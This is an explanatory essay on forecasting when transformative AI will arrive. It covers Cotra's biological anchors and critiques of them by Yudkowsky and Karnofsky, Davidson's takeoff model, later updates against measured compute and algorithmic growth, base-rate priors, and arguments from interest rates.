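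She applied this reasoning to every anchor by setting to zero the probability that less than 10²³ FLOP would be enough and reducing the probability that the requirement was between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime anchor and 10% in the short-horizon anchor, but less than 5% in each of the others. The argument is weaker than it looks. Companies do not spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a method until they have some reason to think it will work, so a cheap route to transformative AI could have existed in 2020 without anyone knowing about it.

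For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated the computation in every nervous system that has contributed to the search for human intelligence. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Most animals with neurons have been tiny, so she took a nematode worm as the average ancestor, with 10⁴ FLOP per second, and assumed that 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP

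Researchers could probably do better than evolution, for example by keeping populations smaller and using clearer measures of success. But the figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate anything except nervous systems, and Cotra let the two errors roughly offset each other.

The genome anchor falls conceptually between the other two. Evolution searched among genomes rather than specifying each synapse, and a human genome holds only about 750 million bytes. If researchers could find a similarly compact description of a learning brain, they would have far fewer parameters to fit, although each test would still take a generation. Cotra doubted this approach because nobody builds models that way and because it implied too low a cost for efficient learning. If the number of bytes in a mouse's genome determined the amount of data, the model that learns video games would cost less than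 $3 million to train, yet nobody had produced one.

The last 10% covers the possibility that none of the anchors is high enough. Cotra thought that about as much computation as evolution used would very probably suffice, provided that developers also had the right data and training environments. The calculated chance of transformative AI can therefore never exceed 90%, however much computation becomes available.

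The weights are the least objective part of the report, and Cotra told Filan that almost all the criticism she received was about them. Some readers thought the lifetime anchor was right, while others thought nothing much below the evolution anchor would work. She had first weighted every anchor equally and found that this barely changed the median date but substantially changed the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years. That is a problem because Open Philanthropy most wanted to know the near-term chance.

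In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, a review of an early draft, David Roodman objected mainly to the "ecumenical" approach of combining so many anchors. Whether a weighted average is appropriate depends on what the anchors are. If one of them is correct and nobody knows which, averaging them is right, and a very wide result accurately reflects the uncertainty. If they are six imprecise measurements of the same quantity, a statistician would combine them so that their errors partly cancel, which would give a much narrower range. Cotra presents them as rival hypotheses, which supports averaging, but they share so many inputs that they are less distinct than their separate listing suggests.

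### What developers can afford

All of these requirements assume the algorithms of 2020. Cotra then projected three trends that bring a requirement within reach.

The first is algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance at image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three years because researchers can work directly on improving an image recognition score, but cannot measure their progress toward a transformative model that does not exist yet. She also limited the total gain to between one and five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. As Astral Codex Ten points out, she wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component, and it later turned out to be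 by far her largest error.

The second trend is the price of computation, which she expected to halve every two and a half years and level off after falling by a factor of about a million.

The third factor is willingness to spend. Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025 and that this amount would then double every two years. She capped spending at 1% of the gross domestic product of the world's largest economy, a limit she based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Developers would reach that cap in the early 2040s, and their spending could then grow only as fast as the economy.

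### One year worked through

A simplified version of the calculation for 2050 shows how the parts fit together. Between 2020 and 2050, the price of computation halves 12 times, so a dollar buys about 4,000 times as much, or 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If the largest economy produces $50 trillion a year by then, the spending cap is $500 billion. With a halving time of two and a half years, better algorithms multiply the value of each FLOP by another 4,000:

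4 × 10²⁰ × 5 × 10¹¹ × 4,000 ≈ 10³⁶ FLOP

The largest training run anyone could afford in 2050 would be equivalent to 10³⁶ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. The next step is to estimate the probability, for each anchor, that this would be enough. Cotra gave each anchor its own probability distribution. A rough substitute is a bell curve around each median with a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude.

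| Anchor | Weight | Chance that 10³⁶ FLOP is enough | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 98% | 4.9% |
| Short horizon | 15% | 89% | 13.4% |
| Genome | 10% | 73% | 7.3% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 65% | 19.4% |
| Long horizon | 20% | 31% | 6.2% |
| Evolution | 10% | 11% | 1.1% |
| None of these | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 52% |

Cotra's own figure for 2050 is 47%. For 2030, the shortcut gives 12% and her model gives 8%, partly because her model reduces the probability of the lowest compute requirements and the shortcut does not. Repeating the calculation for every year produces the curve.

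The table also shows that by 2050 the lifetime and short-horizon anchors have contributed nearly all the probability they can, while the evolution anchor has contributed almost nothing. The medium-horizon anchor supplies more than a third of the total. Anyone who is sure that horizons must be long should therefore expect a much later date than Cotra's, or a much earlier one if they are sure that horizons can be short.

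### The headline date and its revisions

Sources quote the report's median date for transformative AI as 2050, 2052 or about 2055. Epoch AI reports that the model's median is 2052 and that Cotra rounded it to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The 2055 figure comes from Karnofsky's lay summary, which rounds more loosely. The model gives a 10% chance by 2031 and a 78% chance by 2100.

Cotra thought this curve was too high for the next few years, because regulation or some other unforeseen obstacle could cause delays. She also thought it was too low for dates more than fifty years away, because by then researchers would probably have found routes to transformative AI other than scaling up the methods of 2020. She told Filan that her own distribution was somewhat wider than the model's, and put her uncertainty at roughly 10 to 80 years.

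Cotra published aggressive and conservative forecasts alongside her best guess to show the effect of more optimistic or pessimistic inputs. The evolution anchor alone is about as conservative as the framework gets, and even it gives about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100, according to Karnofsky's summary.

Pessimism about supply can have nearly as large an effect. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* kept Cotra's training requirements but replaced her supply trends with the median forecasts of superforecasters in a 2022 tournament. This moved the median date to about 2090, four decades later than hers.

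Cotra herself moved the other way, bringing her median forward to 2040 in an August 2022 update. Her expected wait fell from 30 years in 2020 to 18, and only two years of that 12-year drop came from the passage of time. Astral Codex Ten wrote in 2026 that her timelines are "probably even shorter now", but this is a guess and gives no new date. The 2040 figure is a personal forecast from more than four years ago, so it should not be taken as her current view, still less as a result of the 2020 model.

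### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole method in a December 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He wrote much of it as a fictional dialogue. Alexander (2022) describes the dispute in *Biological Anchors* and notes that Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did. Yudkowsky offered few numbers, though he had, not entirely seriously, given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030.

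Yudkowsky mainly argues that the amount of computation in a brain does not constrain how engineers will build AI. They will use whatever methods they discover, and a new method may need a very different amount. Astral Codex Ten compares the kind of change he expected to aviation, which went from nobody being able to build an airplane in 1900 to people building them in 1920. Knowing how much power a bird uses in flight would not have let anyone in 1900 predict when airplanes would arrive.

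One possible reply is that a better method just gets the same result with less computation, and Alexander observes that Cotra's model already includes algorithmic progress. This reply works if improvements arrive gradually, but not if a discovery cuts the required computation by a factor of a million in one year, because Cotra assumes the requirement halves only every two to three years.

Yudkowsky reluctantly suggested his own anchor. According to Alexander, he thought the right comparison for training was somewhere between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and childhood, in which an intelligent mind learns as much as it can from its experience. He expected new paradigms to make AI training less like evolution and more like childhood.

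Cotra estimates that the human brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP during childhood, before her adjustments, and that evolution took 10⁴¹ FLOP. All her other anchors lie between these two. She and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less about which amounts of computation are possible than about how quickly research will move from the high end of the range to the low end. Cotra gave the childhood anchor a weight of 5% and expected slow, steady improvement, while Yudkowsky expected leaps. The range spans 17 orders of magnitude, which is too wide to refute either view.

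### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* responds to skeptics in general rather than to Yudkowsky by name. Karnofsky was co-head of Open Philanthropy at the time, so he was not a disinterested party. He accepts most of the criticism. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build transformative AI with a single enormous training run, and expects instead that many narrower systems will spread through the economy and attract money, data and talent, until some combination of them can automate enough of science. He also agrees that computation is probably not the only obstacle, and that a breakthrough could bring AI much sooner than the model implies.

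Karnofsky argued that the method still limits which forecasts are reasonable. Cotra projects that by 2060 developers will be able to afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing for a model ten times the size of a brain, and by 2100 as much computation as evolution used. Anyone who still expects no transformative AI by then, he argued, has to name some other obstacle and explain why decades of well-funded research will not remove it. He gave his own probabilities and the range he could understand someone else holding.

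| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he considered reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

His estimate for 2100 is lower than the model's 78%. He says he lowered his 2060 estimate somewhat because he thinks people who make such an extraordinary claim bear some burden of proof.

The reply succeeds against very late dates. If a large training run of a familiar kind would be enough, better methods can only bring the date forward, so Yudkowsky's expectation of such methods strengthens the case against a long wait. But the limit is not strict, because it depends on trial and error being able to teach a machine the necessary skills. Karnofsky admits that some tasks may be unlearnable, or that developers may be unable to set up suitable training. A skeptic who believes this can accept all of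 Cotra's arithmetic and still not expect AGI before 2100.

The reply is a much weaker argument against early dates. Even if a certain amount of computation would be enough, less might also be enough, so the anchors give little reason to rule out a probability above 50% by 2036. Karnofsky's upper limit for that year rests on a separate, informal argument that every story he had heard about such early arrival needed several uncertain things to go right. He also says that the model somewhat understates the case for 2036 because it omits the possibility that profits from AI will pay for faster progress. Yudkowsky's objection applies fully here and undermines any reading of 2052 as the most likely date, since the model omits methods that need less computation and would make AI arrive earlier.

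Yudkowsky's expectation of an earlier date has so far held up better than his reason for it. Astral Codex Ten reports that by 2026 most serious forecasts had moved to between the late 2020s and the 2040s, but that no new paradigm of the kind he described had appeared. Progress had come largely from larger data centers and more efficient training, the factors Cotra had chosen to measure. Yudkowsky had also argued that either deep learning would succeed quickly or the search for an alternative would, and that both possibilities pointed to a date before 2050. That argument did not depend on which happened, and it has held up better than his claim that a forecaster could learn nothing useful from counting FLOP.

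## Tom Davidson's model and the test of compute forecasts against later data

Cotra assumed that AI would not affect its own rate of progress before someone trained a transformative model, so her projections for spending, chip prices and algorithms each follow a fixed curve. Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, dropped this assumption in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). He still compared the computation AGI requires with what developers can afford, but in his model partly capable AI attracts money and does some of the research. According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median date from about 2053 to 2043.

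### How partial automation speeds up research

Davidson defines AGI as AI that can readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that firms could profitably switch to AI with less than a year of engineering and reorganization. He measures progress by the share of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, that AI can readily perform. In his central estimate, going from 1% to 20% takes a 100-fold increase in effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes a further 10,000-fold increase.

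The loop begins when a training run produces AI that can do a noticeable share of the work and investors see what it is worth. Davidson estimates that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, while the world was spending only about $100 billion a year on hardware research and $20 billion on AI software research. More money then goes into both kinds of research and into larger training runs. The AI also does part of the research, and Davidson expects it to automate AI research sooner than the rest of the economy. Chips and algorithms therefore improve faster, which gives the next training run more effective compute and produces AI that can do a larger share of the work.

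The algorithmic part of the loop depends on how much algorithms improve with extra research. In Davidson's model, each doubling of research inputs produces 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, an increase to about 2.4 times the previous level. If effective compute grew only 2.5 times a year, AI would take ten years to cross the 10,000-fold gap between 20% and 100%. Davidson expects growth of more than 5 times a year at that stage, which would shorten the crossing to less than six years. He thinks 100 times a year is possible, which would shorten it to two. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives his best guess as about three years.

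In this model, a larger gap between 20% and 100% automation brings AGI closer if the requirement for AGI stays the same, because AI becomes useful for research sooner and has longer to speed up progress. Davidson found that narrowing the gap enough to shorten the time between the two points by two years delays AGI by three.

One reader objected that people will hand over all of AI research only if they trust the results, and that checking AI's work may be the last task left to them. Davidson agreed that this could delay full automation in practice, but replied that he was forecasting what AI could readily do. This answer supports his definition more than his date, because AI must be in use to speed up AI research. If laboratories take a few years to adopt each generation of AI, research will speed up later than the model implies.

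### A requirement from scaling laws

Davidson's median requirement for AGI was 10³⁶ FLOP with the algorithms of 2020, roughly the middle of Cotra's combined distribution. Epoch AI tried to estimate the requirement without using brains at all. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* (2023) starts from a scaling law, an equation that predicts how badly a language model will do at guessing the next piece of text:

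L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training text, so the last two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. E is the error that would remain at any size, because human writing is partly unpredictable. As L approaches E, a judge needs to read more text to tell the model's writing from a human expert's. Epoch AI estimates how much computation a model would need for its writing to be indistinguishable from an expert's over roughly the length of a scientific paper, on the theory that such a model could do transformative scientific work. A typical paper has about 5,600 tokens, or word fragments. Epoch AI's staff guessed that a human judge needs about 53 times as much text as an ideal one, so the model would have to fool the ideal judge for only about 106 tokens. The resulting estimate is a soft upper bound, since someone may find a way to automate reasoning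 that takes less computation than imitating human writing. After lowering the requirement to allow for this, and adding projections of investment, hardware and algorithms, Epoch AI got a median of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084.

The weak point is the step from writing to research, because an AI could produce a convincing paper about an experiment without being able to run one or choose one worth running. The factor of 53 also came from an internal poll, and Epoch AI calls it perhaps the most subjective number in the model. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reran the model with a forecasting tournament's numbers for investment and algorithms. The model still implied transformative AI by 2070, but the forecasters had given that less than a 20% chance when asked directly. They evidently did not accept that enough computation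 of this kind would produce transformative AI.

### Crox's check of the inputs

By 2025, Epoch AI had measured several of the trends that Cotra and Davidson had to project. John Crox put the measurements into Davidson's model in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025). The table gives each quantity as a yearly multiple, so 1.19 means growth of 19% a year. The original figures for physical compute and algorithmic efficiency are derived from the settings Crox lists.

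| Yearly growth | Davidson's model | Crox's update |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world income spent on chips | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Share of chips used to train AI | 1.55 | 2.5 |
| Inputs to hardware research | 1.01 | 1.14 |
| Inputs to software research | 1.18 | 2.4 |
| Physical training compute | about 1.9 | 4 to 5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 1.25 | 3 |
| Effective compute | about 2.5 | about 12 |

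Crox left the first row unchanged because the AI boom had not yet greatly increased chip production. Crox inferred the 2.4 for software research from Epoch AI's finding that algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year, by calculating the growth in research that would explain that rate (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3).

He also lowered Davidson's estimate of the compute needed for AGI. He guessed that the best AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and estimated that they had about 10²⁷ effective FLOP. On Davidson's scale, going from 2.5% to full automation takes a little over five orders of magnitude more effective compute, so AGI would need about 2 × 10³² FLOP, 5,000 times less than Davidson had assumed.

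| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox then built three scenarios in a spreadsheet, two of which slow growth to allow for rising costs. They put full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035, with a mean of about 2030. There is little time left for the earliest to prove correct. Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but doesn't mention that this result also depends on the lower requirement. Epoch AI's growth rates alone move the date only to late 2034.

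### What growth did the forecasters expect?

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and that it actually grew by a factor of 10.7. He gets 10.7, which is close to Crox's 12, by multiplying 3.6 for physical compute by 3.0 for algorithms. The expected figure of 3.6 looks like a slip, because he gives the same number for the measured growth of physical compute alone.

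Crox's figure for Davidson's original model is 2.5. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 give almost exactly the same result. She had spending double every two years (1.41 times a year) and the price of computation halve every two and a half years (1.32). If algorithms also halve the requirement every two and a half years, the middle of her range, the product is

1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32 ≈ 2.5

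She expected spending to rise faster than this before 2025, so no single rate describes her whole forecast, but 2.5 summarizes it better than 3.6.

The difference matters a good deal over the twelve orders of magnitude that Alexander speaks of crossing, which would take a developer from the 10²³ FLOP of GPT-3 to 10³⁵. At a constant annual growth factor g, this takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(g) years.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Years needed | Date, starting from 2020 |
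|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 30.2 | 2050 |
| 3.6 | 21.6 | 2042 |
| 10.7 | 11.7 | 2032 |
| 12 | 11.1 | 2031 |

A rate of 2.5 gives 2050, close to Cotra's median. If she had really expected 3.6, her date should have been nearly a decade earlier.

Alexander blames the error almost entirely on algorithms. That seems right for Cotra's forecast, at least so far. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and a comment under Crox's post cites an Epoch AI estimate of $400 million for GPT-4.5. That factor of 2.5 is small next to twelve orders of magnitude. But Davidson's model underestimated physical compute nearly as much as it underestimated algorithms. With his original rates, the wait in the example is 32 years. Correcting algorithms alone cuts it to 16, and correcting physical compute alone cuts it to 17.

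Physical compute may not keep growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6 in a year. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of 4.5 a year while capacity grows by 2.6, each run has to use a larger share of the chips or last longer, and the share multiplied by the duration has to rise tenfold about every four years. Cotra and Davidson ignored the length of runs, although longer runs have contributed to the measured growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats one year as a soft limit on the length of a run.

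### Why algorithmic progress was faster than expected

The image-recognition study that Cotra relied on measured how much computation was needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 classifier. According to Astral Codex Ten, this was an easy task by later standards. Researchers had already found most of the ways to reduce the computation it needed, while many remained to be found for harder tasks. Researchers later found that the apparent speed of progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks.

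This explains much of the error, but Cotra's adjustment also contributed. The study's halving time equals a gain of 1.7 times a year, which she lowered to about 1.3. Even 1.7 may have been low for image classification. Davidson cites a later Epoch AI analysis that put the doubling time for the same quantity at ten months, or a gain of 2.3 times a year.

Estimates of algorithmic progress in language models now differ by far more than Cotra's error. Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives about 3 times a year for 2012 to 2023, counting only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives roughly 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. That estimate comes from a line drawn through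 the models that had reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far, and it includes improvements from post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant.

A commenter on the forum copy of the post calls the MIRI figure an overestimate but considers 3 too low for catch-up progress. A developer trying to match an existing model can train a cheap one on that model's outputs, which researchers call distillation, but nobody can do this for a level of ability that no model has reached. A forecast of the first AGI depends on the rate at which the leading developers improve, so replacing 3 with 60 in Davidson's model would be a mistake.

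Part of the disagreement may come from treating efficiency as a single number. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that saves a factor of 2 in compute for a training run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and a factor of 1,000 for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If most pre-training gains grow with scale, as MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues, a study of a small image classifier would miss most of the gains that the same kind of research later brought to large models. Measuring ability by benchmarks adds another difficulty, because Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find in *The Price of Progress* that much recent benchmark progress was possible only with more costly models.

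### Two warnings about the method

Alexander credits two of Cotra's critics with anticipating the problem. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that her model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue and computation would keep getting cheaper. He added, almost as an aside, that her forecast of algorithmic progress deserved even less trust. He was right that one or two inputs controlled the result, but he focused mostly on the wrong one, since Cotra got the price of computation roughly right.

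Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, made the more useful criticism that the model was probably overconfident because it used fixed halving times for price and algorithms instead of ranges that change over time. He also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, though he had two more years of data. Alexander notes that her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. Ranges would have raised that chance. In the twelve-order example, changing only the algorithmic rate from 1.25 to 3 halves the wait, so even a modest probability on 3 would have given the 2030s a noticeable probability.

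However, ranges help only if they are wide enough to include the true value. Epoch AI gave ranges for nearly every input to the Direct Approach, but replaced its estimates for both investment and algorithms within months of publication. Cotra used a fixed number for algorithmic progress, so her headline date gave readers no indication of how much it depended on that number.

### The requirement

Researchers can check forecast growth rates against new data every year, but they can't do the same for the amount of computation AGI requires, because nobody has built AGI. Even building the first one would show only that a certain amount was enough, and less might have worked.

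*Contra Alexander's half-defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. The first claim is right, and the second may be, though no measurement supports it yet. Crox's lower figure depends on his guess that AI could automate 2.5% of research tasks in 2024, which he admits is hard to ground in data. He adds that the forecast would change substantially if the true figure were 0.25% or 15%. Alexander remarks that the resulting date of 2030 matches current opinion, but this is weak confirmation because the guess and the opinion are both based on the same impression of recent AI's capabilities.

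The choice of compute requirement can move the date as far as all of Crox's corrections together. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who preferred a median requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, reported in a comment under Davidson's post that the original model put AGI in mid-2028 with that requirement, without the faster growth that Epoch AI later measured. *A proposed method for forecasting AI* uses the scaling-law approach and gives a central range of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP for the requirement, with an upper bound of about 10⁴⁰.

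This uncertainty matters more if growth is slow. At 2.5 times a year, each order of magnitude takes two and a half years, so the range from 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ covers more than twelve years. At 12 times a year, it covers less than five. But Crox doubts that companies can keep up the present pace much beyond 2030, when the next generation of data centers would cost each of them hundreds of billions of dollars. He calculates that without help from AI researchers, the largest model of 2029 would have about 5 × 10³¹ effective FLOP. If Davidson's original requirement of 10³⁶ is right, that model would still fall short by a factor of 20,000. Closing the gap would take about six years at the slower growth Crox assumes for the early 2030s, or eleven if growth fell to 2.5 times a year.

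## Estimates from base rates and from interest rates

Some forecasters base their estimates of when AGI will arrive on how often comparable research projects have succeeded, or on what investors appear to expect. They leave out how AI works, so they don't have to estimate how much computation AGI requires.

### The rule of succession

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), published two years before Davidson's compute model, describes someone who goes into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun. Once a year she learns how many people work on AI, how much computation they use, and that AGI does not exist yet. Davidson asked what probability she should give to AGI arriving in the coming decades. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

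The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered a similar problem, the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and takes the fraction of successes. AI research went 64 years without producing AGI, from 1956 to 2020, so the adjusted record has one success in 66 attempts, and the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/66. The chance over the 16 years to 2036 is 20%.

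Davidson thinks this is too high because the rule's starting point is absurd. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. The rule's answers also depend on trivial choices, such as counting each month as an attempt instead of each year, which raises the chance within ten years to 99%.

He therefore generalized the rule. After n failed attempts, the chance that the next one succeeds is

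1 / (γ + n/α)

Here 1/γ is the first-trial probability, the chance that the first attempt succeeds. The number of virtual successes, α, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 100 attempts fail. With α = 0.1, the estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds drops to 1/1,100, which Davidson considers a large overreaction. With α = 10, it drops only to 1/110, which he considers too small a change. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. Laplace's rule is the case where γ = 2 and α = 1.

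With one virtual success, the chance of AGI within the next m years simplifies to m / (γ + n + m − 1). By 2026 there have been 70 failed years, and 24 remain until 2050. For a first-trial probability of 1/300 the result is

24 / (300 + 70 + 24 − 1) = 24/393 ≈ 6%

| First-trial probability | Chance per year in 2026 | Chance by 2050 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,070 | 2% | 3095 |
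| 1/300 | 1/370 | 6% | 2395 |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 12% | 2195 |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 25% | 2097 |

The formula gives little support to the common argument that AGI must be far away because researchers have tried for so long and failed. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI within 24 years is 6% after 70 years of failure, and it would be only 7.4% if research were starting now. A very low forecast has to come from a belief that AGI was always likely to take many centuries.

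### Choosing a reference class

The first-trial probability comes from reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble the one in question. Davidson used four.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability | Davidson's view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | Most informative |
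| Developments that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | About ten, of which he expected fewer than 0.5 to arrive in a decade | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Chance of a solution in any year is about 1/170 | About 1/170 | Least informative |

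The reference class with the best data resembles AGI the least. The most relevant class includes only successes and omits all fields whose efforts failed, so Davidson lowered his cautious estimate. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure, and wrote that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more in either direction.

### Counting effort instead of years

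A calendar year is a crude unit, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson's second version instead counts each 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers have ever put into AI as one trial. He took 4.3% a year as the normal growth of a research field and estimated that AI research was growing by about 11%. At that rate, a calendar year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in a normal field. This increases the number of both past failures and future trials, but the future trials matter more when the first-trial probability is low. In the example above, the chance by 2050 rises from 6% to about 11% if the field keeps growing at the same rate.

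His third version counts each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run as one attempt to build AGI. To set the odds, he assumed that one doubling of total research is worth about five doublings of computation. The results depend on future spending, so he averaged a low case, in which the largest run costs $100 million by 2036, with a high case of $100 billion. Developers passed the low figure about a decade early, with GPT-4.5, so failed attempts have accumulated faster than his low case allowed.

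Davidson focused on 2036, and his central estimates of the chance of AGI by then are 4% counting years, 8% counting research and 15% counting computation. The computation estimate is high partly because he gave half the weight to starting the count very recently, when the largest training run first matched two weeks of a brain's computation (about 10²¹ FLOP), which leaves out most of the failures. He then combined all three versions, assigned a 10% initial chance to AGI being impossible, and got 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). He also calculated that the central figure for 2036 would fall to 4.6% if 2025 ended without AGI.

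### How much weight base rates deserve

The answer depends heavily on the reference class, a choice nobody can justify. Moving from 1/1,000 to 1/100 multiplies the chance by 2050 almost sixfold, and the historical evidence doesn't rule out either number. The start date matters less. If the count begins in 2000, roughly when computers as powerful as a brain first became affordable, the 6% in the example becomes 7%. Starting the count in 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers the chance to 0.3%, but only if a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year now. Davidson weighted ancient years by population, economic growth or technological progress, which makes the seven millennia before 1956 equivalent to between 139 and 220 modern years. The chance by 2050 is then about 4%.

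The formula also treats every year as equally promising, although nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These models give much lower probabilities at first, but after about 50 years their estimates are within a factor of two of the simple formula's, because they include no assumption about how many steps remain.

As that last assumption suggests, the method's more serious weakness is that it excludes all evidence about how close AI is to AGI. Davidson acknowledges this and compares it to using base rates to predict the release of the next iPhone after Apple has announced the date. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term figures too high, since AI was then clearly nowhere near AGI. Given the AI of 2026, it could easily make them too low.

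He replies that the result is a starting point, which people should adjust for other evidence. A 6% chance by 2050 means odds of about 1 to 15. To reach even odds, a forecaster would have to think that present AI is 15 times as likely to exist in a world where AGI arrives by 2050 as in one where it doesn't. If the starting point is 12%, the factor is 7. These are large factors, but someone impressed by AI that writes working software could accept them. The base rate is most useful to people who find the other evidence weak, and it gives them a reason not to set their probability much below a few percent.

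### What low interest rates imply

Market prices should in principle reflect the evidence that base rates leave out, because an investor who knows something about AI can profit by trading on it. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used this idea, the efficient market hypothesis, to infer investors' expectations about AI from long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation.

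If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save, since an extra dollar will matter little to them later. More of them want to borrow, fewer want to lend, and the interest rate rises. If they expect AI to kill everyone, saving again becomes less attractive, because they may not live to spend the money. Both hope and fear should therefore raise rates. A simplified textbook formula for the real rate r is

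r ≈ ρ + δ + σg

where ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance of a catastrophe after which money is useless, g is the expected growth of consumption, and σ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With ρ = 1%, no catastrophe, σ = 2 and growth of 1%, the rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 10%, it would be 21%.

Investors are not certain of anything like this, so the effect on actual bonds would be smaller. If they see a 50% chance that in 30 years they will be dead or so rich that a bond's payment would not matter to them, they will pay half as much for a 30-year bond, which raises its yield by about 2.3 percentage points. A 10% chance raises it by only 0.35 points, which would be hard to notice among the other influences on yields. Low rates are therefore evidence against a confident belief in early transformative AI, but investors could accept Davidson's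 12% by 2050 and hardly change what they pay for bonds.

In 2023, real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors are right and transformative AI is unlikely within that time, or investors badly underestimate how soon it will come. If they do underestimate it, betting against long-term bonds would be profitable, but only if other investors change their minds while money still matters.

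The argument holds only if real rates follow expected growth in practice. In a later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the three economists tested this with inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and with surveys of expected inflation in many countries. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) summarizes the paper's 2026 version as finding that countries with higher expected and actual growth tend to have higher medium-term real rates. Earlier research, much of it on short-term rates, had found a weak or negative relationship.

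### Could AGI lower interest rates?

Critics have mostly disputed the link between growth and saving. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that different kinds of economic growth could affect saving differently. If AI only gave people more of what they already buy, extra money would be worth much less to them. But if it also created new things worth having, such as treatments that slow aging, people might want to save more to afford them.

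The economist Caleb Maresca has published models that point in opposite directions. In one, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households that are wealthier when transformative AI arrives control more of the automated labor. Households compete to save before then, but interest rates still rise to between 10% and 16% in the baseline scenarios, compared with about 3% without the competition. If this model is right, low rates are even stronger evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon.

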